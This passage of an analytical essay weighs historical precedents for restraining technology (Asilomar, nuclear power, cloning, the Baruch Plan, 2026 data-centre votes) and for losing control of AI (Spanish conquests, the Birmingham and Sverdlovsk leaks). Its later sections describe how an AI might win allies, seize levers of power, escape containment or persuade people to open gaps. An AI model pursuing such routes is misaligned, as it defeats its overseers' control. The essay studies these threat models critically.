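In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments that joined DNA from different species. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, but that a few experiments should remain off limits. Precautions for the riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

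The pause had lasted about eight months. The American government turned the precautions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. Asilomar is a good precedent for stopping until researchers agree on precautions, but not for giving up a technology. The pause was also fairly easy to arrange, because only a few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and nobody had anything to sell. Insulin from engineered bacteria didn't reach patients until 1982.

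Scientists can keep up a taboo for much longer than eight months, but a few of them can end it. For decades climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

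### Nuclear power and modified crops

Opposition can slow a technology without a worldwide ban, as it did with nuclear power. Protesters, voters and regulators restricted nuclear power in many countries, especially after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Italians voted against it in 1987, closed their last reactors in 1990, and voted against its return in 2011. AI Impacts reports that safety oversight made plants in the United States about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, the cost had fallen by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. Because companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, so opposition to using the technology also slowed its development.

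Opponents can succeed in restricting a technology and still be wrong. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have sometimes cost tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, and considers public support for the current safety rules a serious mistake. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well.

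Environmental groups and shoppers in Europe opposed genetically modified crops, and from 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new ones. European farmers still grow very little modified food apart from one type of maize, mostly in Spain. But more than 90% of the maize and soybeans grown in the United States is modified. European farmers also feed imported modified soybeans to their animals.

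Other countries went ahead in both cases, as Vinge predicted, but this did little harm to the countries that held back. Italy buys electricity from France, which gets most of its power from reactors, and modified maize in Iowa doesn't threaten a farmer in Austria. Losing a race matters much more when the winner can use the technology against you or have an accident that kills you, and a country that banned superintelligence would face both risks.

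AI Impacts also argues that someone who fears nuclear waste will think two plants about twice as bad as one, so closing half of them removes half the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban that worked only as well as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

### Human cloning

The ban on human reproductive cloning has held much more widely. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, but no treaty forbids cloning people. Even so, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone in the nearly thirty years since Dolly. Grace emphasizes that countries reached similar rules on human reproduction without any formal agreement. After a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, edited the genes of babies in 2018,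 a Chinese court sent him to prison.

Human cloning is a real difficulty for Vinge's premise about watching rivals, because a small clinic would be easy to hide. Most people find cloning a child repellent, and a doctor who did it would lose the respect of colleagues even where it was legal. But the temptation is small, because Dolly took 277 attempts, few patients would want a clone, and a government hoping for cloned geniuses would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up.

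Revulsion can also fade. The idea of fertilising human eggs in a laboratory horrified many people until 1978, when the first baby conceived this way was born healthy. Doctors now use the technique every day. A taboo is probably least reliable against a technology that works well the first time somebody tries it.

### The Baruch Plan

Atomic weapons fit Vinge's argument best. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would send inspectors everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

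The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It objected to losing its veto and to inspections on that scale, and it was already working on its own bomb. The negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Very few countries could have built a bomb at the time, and they needed enormous factories to do it. The two sides still failed to agree on controls, because the bomb gave a huge advantage and neither side would act first and trust the other to follow.

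A treaty without inspections can fail even after everyone signs it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme to make them. AI Impacts considers this the best example of a government secretly doing what others would condemn.

But efforts to limit nuclear weapons worked better on countries other than the leading rivals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who collected the 55 AI analogies, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty helped, and so did American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. These abandoned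 programmes are the best evidence that countries sometimes give up a technology with great military value, though none of these countries had to trust an equal rival to give it up too.

### Whether Japan gave up the gun

People who think technology can be controlled often cite Japan. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese had been among the world's leading users of firearms but stopped using them after 1637 and went back to swords for more than two centuries. If that were true, a whole society would have given up a decisive weapon it already knew how to make.

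Historians of Japan reject the story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, shows that villagers owned guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and keeping animals off their crops. In the main parts of one domain, Kumamoto, the lord counted 1,630 village guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number was rising when Perrin thought guns were disappearing. In Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. An order of 1588 told villagers to hand over all their weapons, including firearms, but officials mostly used it to stop them carrying swords, which were a mark of rank.

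Japan's rulers regulated guns, and its armies made little progress with them. But the country had hardly any wars for two hundred years, so its rulers had little reason to improve their weapons. *A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, raises this problem and expresses doubt that a peaceful, closed, feudal society could prove anything general about controlling technology.

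The story has lasted partly because people can use it to support different arguments. Enomoto found it in the work of gun-control supporters and of an American gun-rights advocate, who argued that only a dictatorship could have managed such a ban. Maas's article also lists a 250-year ban on firearms among its examples of restraint. His case doesn't depend on this one bad example, but the error is a reason to check the others.

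### What made restraint last

The cases differ in how much the builders stood to gain, how easily others could see them building, how many people could build and how widely others disapproved:

| Technology | Gain to whoever builds it | Easy to see? | Producers | Shared revulsion | What restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines | Small | Yes | Many farms | Among labourers | Probably a local delay of years or decades |
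| Recombinant DNA | Small at first | Partly | Few laboratories | No, mainly caution | A pause of eight months, then rules |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Few companies | In some countries | Decades without it in Italy, little effect in France |
| Modified crops | Moderate | Partly | Few seed companies | In much of Europe | Decades of delay in most of Europe, little elsewhere |
| Human cloning | Small | No | Few skilled teams | Almost everywhere | No confirmed case since 1997 |
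| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Very large | Only with inspectors | Two rivals | Not enough to matter | None between the rivals |

Low profit seems to matter most in whether opposition succeeds. There was little profit at stake in the pause on recombinant DNA and in the worldwide success against cloning, while the Baruch Plan failed because the potential gains were too high, even though there were few producers. Visible facilities matter more when the temptation to develop a technology is strong, as the later nuclear inspections suggest, but are hardly necessary when people don't want it anyway. Moral revulsion can spread between countries without a treaty, though Europe's dislike of genetically modified crops didn't spread across the Atlantic.

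Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and someone else might have picked different ones. Maas has a list of about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons nobody built, such as a bomb designed by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. When a government abandons a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked.

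Some of Maas's examples have little to do with opposition. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries might explain it at least as well. The mechanised sawmill is a more useful example. He says people in England did not adopt it for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned it. If so, even an imaginary law can discourage investors, who do not want to put money into something a court might shut down.

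### Whether AI is too valuable to give up

The main objection to all these precedents is that people gave up much less than they would by giving up AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to answer it by looking for cases in which people passed up a large expected gain from a technology because of harm to others. One case is geoengineering, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much. Another is deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines, which might have brought the vaccines more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

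Nobody could have collected most of these sums. A company that cooled the planet would have no way to charge everyone who benefited, and an earlier vaccine might not have earned its maker much more. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, charge their customers directly. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post supporting a petition for "pacing the frontier", raises the concern that the two leading companies have to compete with each other, justify their valuations and pay off their debts.

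Grace argues that a superintelligence nobody can control isn't valuable to its maker. If it would probably kill the people who built it, they have no more reason to build it than to build a machine that only hurts its user. This is right about the finished system, but companies work toward that system through a series of earlier models. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project was far from finished and had nothing to sell before the end. A nuclear-powered aircraft, which the United States gave up on, earns nothing until it flies. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, so stopping at any point means giving up income from the next model, and nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one.

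AI does have some of the features that helped in other cases. Only a few companies can train the most capable models. Training takes very large data centres full of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Governments could therefore track the chips, much as they track uranium. But AI Impacts points out that an inspector might struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a limit on computing that catches every dangerous project today might miss some in a few years. And a finished model is a file, so a thief could copy it far more easily than a reactor.

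AI lacks the two features that protected the ban on cloning, because it is profitable now and people who dislike it often use it anyway. Maas wrote in 2022 that public aversion to AI was absent or weaker than in his cases of restraint. Public aversion has changed more since then than the other features have.

### The votes and the bill of 2026

In 2026 the journalist Karen Hao and others challenged the claim that nobody can stop AI. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, campaigns, worker organising and other opposition worldwide. Hao has argued that calling AI inevitable is a political choice that shuts down debate. The list is good evidence that people are resisting AI, but not of how often they succeed.

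The clearest victories came on 3 November, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the data centres in almost all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

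These votes are a small-scale version of Vinge's problem, because a company that loses in one town can build in another. They resemble the early campaigns against nuclear power, which also began with local objections to particular sites. If enough places refuse, building will become slower and more expensive everywhere. But voters who object to noise and water use might accept a quiet data centre with its own power supply, even if the company used it to train a superintelligence. Their aims overlap with those of people who fear losing control of AI, but only while data centres cause problems for nearby residents.

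Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

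A broad ban is easier to enforce than a narrow one, because inspectors can find a large data centre and check whether it is being used to train any advanced model. But if the ban covers systems that companies already sell, as Reason argues, it requires them to give up a large income, which none of the successful cases did. A narrow ban would cost less, since it leaves most existing products alone. But a company could break it by running the forbidden research on the same computers as its ordinary work, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

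Either ban would apply only in the United States, so Vinge's objection remains. An American ban could still delay development, because the leading companies are American, but the length of the delay would depend on how quickly foreign developers caught up. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, which is the usual excuse for not trying, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down together. The two countries would still have to agree on inspections, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1946.

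## Conquests and laboratory leaks as precedents for losing control

Slowing AI down is worthwhile only if people might otherwise lose control of it. Some writers argue that they might by citing past losses of control, often small bands of invaders who conquered empires or germs that escaped from laboratories. Unlike Skynet's war, these events happened, so they can be evidence about AI if their causes could also apply to it.

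### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo made the best-known argument from conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), five years before *AI 2027*. He was responding to the view that an AI could take over only with godlike technology or more power than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, lost the city and much of his army in 1520, and captured the city the next year. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, took ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies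 who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has few resources, knows little about the place and quarrels with its own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that came to arrest him. The invaders' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and Kokotajlo guesses that diplomatic and strategic skill explains the rest of their advantage. They had experience of earlier conquests, whereas the people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar. Kokotajlo adds that none of this proves anything about AI.

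A few months later, in the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of convincing people to obey you. An invader doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might gain power in the same way. Kokotajlo imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the side with advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

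*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue that an economist wrote with a lot of help from ChatGPT and Gemini and posted in January 2026, uses the same conquests more boldly. It describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical or biological parallels for each. It uses Cortés as an example of how modest advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence can change the course of a civilisation. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage. Its lesson from Pizarro is that a small, "cognitively superior" system only has to capture a few levers of power.

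Pizarro was an illiterate soldier who had steel, horses and the example of Cortés, but he wasn't cognitively superior to Atahualpa. The Spanish conquests are evidence of what better equipment and more experience can do between equally intelligent people. A superintelligence would also be more intelligent than its opponents, which could make the comparison more worrying, but only if intelligence can supply whatever won those wars.

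### Disease, civil war and allies

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's "unfalsifiable stories", objected in 2020 that European diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He pointed out that plague had not helped Albuquerque, and argued that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90%, an invader who seemed to have beaten an enemy 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size.

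That calculation assumes strength falls in proportion to population. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90% of its people may have no working chain of command, so it could lose far more than 90% of its strength. However, neither empire had lost that many people when the Spaniards attacked. The decline reached 90% over the following century, as epidemics recurred.

The early epidemics also mattered because they killed rulers. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for about 80 days. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir in the 1520s. Two of his other sons then fought a civil war, and one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won it when Pizarro arrived.

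By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés also had between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, alongside about 1,000 Spaniards. Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), emphasise that these allies had their own aims. The people of Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded, could reasonably have thought they were using the Spaniards to defeat an old enemy. It is therefore misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire of millions.

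Kokotajlo's argument partly depends on the Spaniards' allies, because he wants to explain how the Spaniards came to rule an alliance in which they were a small minority. Skill is one possible explanation, but more Spaniards also kept arriving while epidemics kept killing their allies. The evidence for Spanish cunning also comes largely from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war. Cortés had a particular reason to look brilliant in his letters to the king, because his expedition was illegal.

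Some of these causes have a closer counterpart in AI than others:

| What helped the invaders | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Allies with grievances | Close: a government, company or faction might use an AI against its rivals |
| Reinforcements from overseas | Close, if the AI can get enough computers to run more copies |
| Unfamiliar weapons and tactics | Plausible: new kinds of cyberattack, for example |
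| Epidemics | Weak: an AI would have to cause one, or benefit from an unrelated disaster |
| Victims who had never heard of such an invasion | Weak: people have discussed hostile AI for decades |

The alliances seem the most useful part of the comparison. To ally with Cortés, the Tlaxcalans only had to think he was less dangerous than the Aztecs. They didn't have to trust him completely or want Spain to rule Mexico. A government that feared losing a war might make a similar judgement about an AI it didn't fully trust.

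The Spaniards could live off local food, whereas an AI would depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. But the Spaniards also depended on the people they conquered. They couldn't speak the languages or govern on their own, so they left many local rulers and the old tribute system in place. People who keep the machines running would have some power over an AI, as those rulers had over the Spaniards, but that power would protect them only if they could act together.

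### Counting the expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He says that the conquistadors didn't have "many failed attempts and a few successes", that the Americas had no other empires as large as the two they attacked, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. Based on Cortés and Pizarro, he had also predicted that he would find a third case, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. That is a fair test of whether other successes exist, but a search for conquerors will mostly miss failed attempts.

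When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. A list of some well-known expeditions from the period gives a more mixed picture than his three cases:

| Expedition | Approximate force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, Malacca, 1511 | 1,000 | Took the port |
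| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | More than 1,000 | Failed to take the city |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 500 at first | Conquered the Aztec Empire |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | Local people drove him off, and he died of a wound |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | Several hundred | Gave up after two campaigns against the Maya |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 on the march inland | Four survivors reached Mexico eight years later |
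| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 | Captured the Inca emperor and later his capital |
| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia, 1536–38 | 170 after heavy losses on the way | Conquered the Muisca |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | Founded nothing, and about half the men survived |
| Coronado, south-western North America, 1540–42 | Several hundred, with over 1,000 allies | Found no rich kingdom and went home |

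Four of these ten expeditions succeeded, but the list leaves out many others, so this isn't an estimate of the true success rate. Some of the failures are also debatable. Coronado never found an empire to fight, so Kokotajlo could fairly leave him out. The failure against the Maya of Yucatán is harder to dismiss, because they were numerous and well organised. Aden is harder still, because it guarded the entrance to the Red Sea and Albuquerque needed it to control the trade. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, the year he failed to take Aden.

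The conquistadors who failed had much the same advantages as those who succeeded, so better weapons and experience were not enough. Pánfilo de Narváez had commanded the army sent to arrest Cortés, and he took steel and horses to Florida. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and used the same tactic of taking chiefs hostage. The successful invaders also found powerful rulers to capture, stores of food, and tribute systems they could take over in Mexico and Peru. Yucatán was divided among many Maya states, so capturing one ruler didn't give an invader control of the others. Ten cases are too few to establish that centralised societies are easier to conquer, but they are a reason to ask what makes a society vulnerable as well as how clever the invader is. Modern countries depend heavily on a few electricity grids and payment systems, so in this respect they may be more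 like the Incas than the Maya.

These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's conclusion that such conquests are only "occasionally" possible. They also didn't make the empires safe. Pizarro turned back twice before the expedition that succeeded, and Montejo's son conquered much of Yucatán in the 1540s. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one conquest in five attempts would be 41%. An AI that failed to take over might similarly get another chance, or developers might build another AI that tried. But people could also learn from the first attempt, as the Mapuche of Chile did when they took up the horse and kept their independence from Spain for centuries.

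### Smallpox in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill in August 1978, when the disease had probably disappeared everywhere else in the world, and died a month later. Her mother caught it from her and recovered. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated the two women's contacts, and nobody else developed smallpox.

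The bacteriologist R. A. Shooter led the government's inquiry. In *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980), he had "no doubt" that Parker's virus came from the laboratory, but couldn't be certain how it reached her. It most probably travelled about eight feet up a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls, though a visitor from the department below might have carried it on their hands or clothes.

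An official advisory group had approved the laboratory in 1976, although it had no airlock, shower or changing room. Its head, Henry Bedson, had a reputation as a careful scientist. The group's inspector came for half a day, saw no smallpox work in progress, didn't notice the panel over the duct in the smallpox room, and accepted Bedson's assurances. Bedson was then promoted and left the experiments to a research student, who said he never supervised her work with the live virus. The laboratory handled more virus than before and did some of the work outside the safety cabinet, without seeking the fresh approval required for such significant changes. By the summer of 1978 the staff were also in a hurry, because the smallpox work had to end that year.

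Shooter concluded that nobody should rely on "human skill and behaviour" as a substitute for physical barriers. The university rejected much of this account, and magistrates dismissed a prosecution against it without publishing reasons. According to the report's foreword, the route of infection remained unexplained. Bedson killed himself before Parker died. WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox’s final victim* quotes his apology to friends and colleagues for having "misplaced the trust" they had put in him.

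Smallpox had already escaped from a London laboratory in 1973, and two people died. In 1966, a milder form infected 73 people in and around Birmingham. The first person infected was probably another photographer, who worked in the same studio as Parker later did. Nobody held a formal inquiry at the time, but Shooter thought the virus had probably come from the laboratory then too.

Unlike a list of conquests, these escapes allow a rough estimate of a rate. A survey in the early 1970s found 19 British establishments holding smallpox virus. If there were about that many from 1966 to 1978, and all three outbreaks began in laboratories, there was one escape for every 80 or so years that a laboratory held the virus. A single laboratory could expect to go decades without an escape, but across all 19 there would be one about every four years. The estimate could be well off, because the number of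 laboratories changed and the 1966 case is uncertain. The true rate could also be higher, since a mild outbreak is easy to blame on something else.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet authorities hid a much deadlier escape. In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated the medical records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructs the outbreak from interviews, graves, autopsy notes and a list of people whose families had received compensation, and identifies 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

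Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that began at a military microbiology facility and ran four kilometres south to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, sheep and cattle died in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores escaped from the facility that day. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

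They couldn't determine what had gone wrong. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate seems too high, because between 1% and 2% of the workers fell ill at a factory nearly three kilometres downwind, and even 2% of the whole city would have been 24,000 people. People closer to the facility could have inhaled more spores, but the cloud was too narrow to cover the city.

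Secrecy probably made the outbreak worse. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military didn't even tell the local health authorities what they were facing, although prompt antibiotics might have saved more people. An AI company or government that lost control of a system would have similar reasons to keep quiet, especially if it had been doing something it had promised not to do.

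### From germs to software

Like the researchers in Vinge's Straumli laboratory, the people in Birmingham and Sverdlovsk knew they were handling something dangerous. The Birmingham case is more useful for AI because the inquiry described how the precautions weakened. A regulator made an exception for a respected scientist, the work changed after the inspection, and a deadline put pressure on the staff. All of this could happen at an AI company whose safety plan had satisfied an auditor. A careless employee could give even a perfectly obedient system access it shouldn't have, so the danger doesn't depend on whether AI systems have aims of their own.

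The analogy with laboratory leaks stops holding when the system itself might try to get out. Germs don't search for gaps, so an engineer can contain them by sealing every duct. A capable, misaligned AI might find an opening that nobody had thought of, or persuade someone to make one. Shooter's advice to prefer physical barriers to human care is still sensible, but barriers for AI would also have to be tested against an opponent trying to get through them.

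Laboratory leaks and AI escapes also differ in how they can end. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak stopped after one release had done its damage. When smallpox escaped in Birmingham, a vaccine already existed. An escaped AI model could be harder to eliminate, because a single surviving copy of its files is enough to run it again. But smallpox can multiply in anyone without immunity, while the largest models need expensive computers, so people have a chance of finding an escaped model by looking for the machines that run it.

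### What a catalogue can establish

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* doesn't include either of these leaks, but it includes many other disasters. To argue that a powerful AI might turn on the people who employ it, the catalogue gives ten examples of hired help that became a threat, from Rome's Praetorian Guard to Microsoft's deal with IBM. A reader might well conclude that hired help usually turns on its employers. But the catalogue would look the same whether history contained 20 such arrangements or 20,000, because it selects cases in which things went wrong. This is *selection bias*, in which the way cases are chosen makes an outcome look more common than it is. The record of failed alarms about technology can have the opposite fault if it leaves out the alarms that proved right.

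A commenter complained that the catalogue ignored successful defences. Life flourishes despite cancer and parasites, and most governments aren't overthrown by their own guards. The author agreed that such cases would have strengthened the article. They would also have helped anyone designing safeguards, who needs to know what the loyal guards had in common.

One of the catalogue's precedents is fictional. It describes Soviet factories that met targets set in tons by making a few huge, useless nails. Another commenter traced the story to a 1954 cartoon in *Krokodil*, a satirical magazine. The cartoon illustrates the danger of a badly chosen target very well, but the catalogue lists it among historical cases.

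The catalogue's introduction says that people easily dismiss warnings about superintelligence as fearmongering because no such system has existed, and that the aim is to show that the worries follow "recurring failure modes in our world". The best defence of the catalogue is that a single real case can be enough for that purpose, since its author wasn't trying to measure how often these things happen. Cortés is a good answer to someone who says that a small group could never end up ruling a much larger society. Failed expeditions, such as those that starved in Florida, matter only when someone asks how likely such a conquest is.

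This defence works for much of the catalogue, but not for the claim, which opens nearly every section, that superintelligence poses a "significant risk of catastrophe". That claim is about likelihood, and a list of disasters can't support it without some idea of how many similar situations ended well. Even then, the success rate of Spanish expeditions would be a poor estimate of the odds for AI, because Cortés needed allies, horses and food, while an AI would need computers and a reason to take over.
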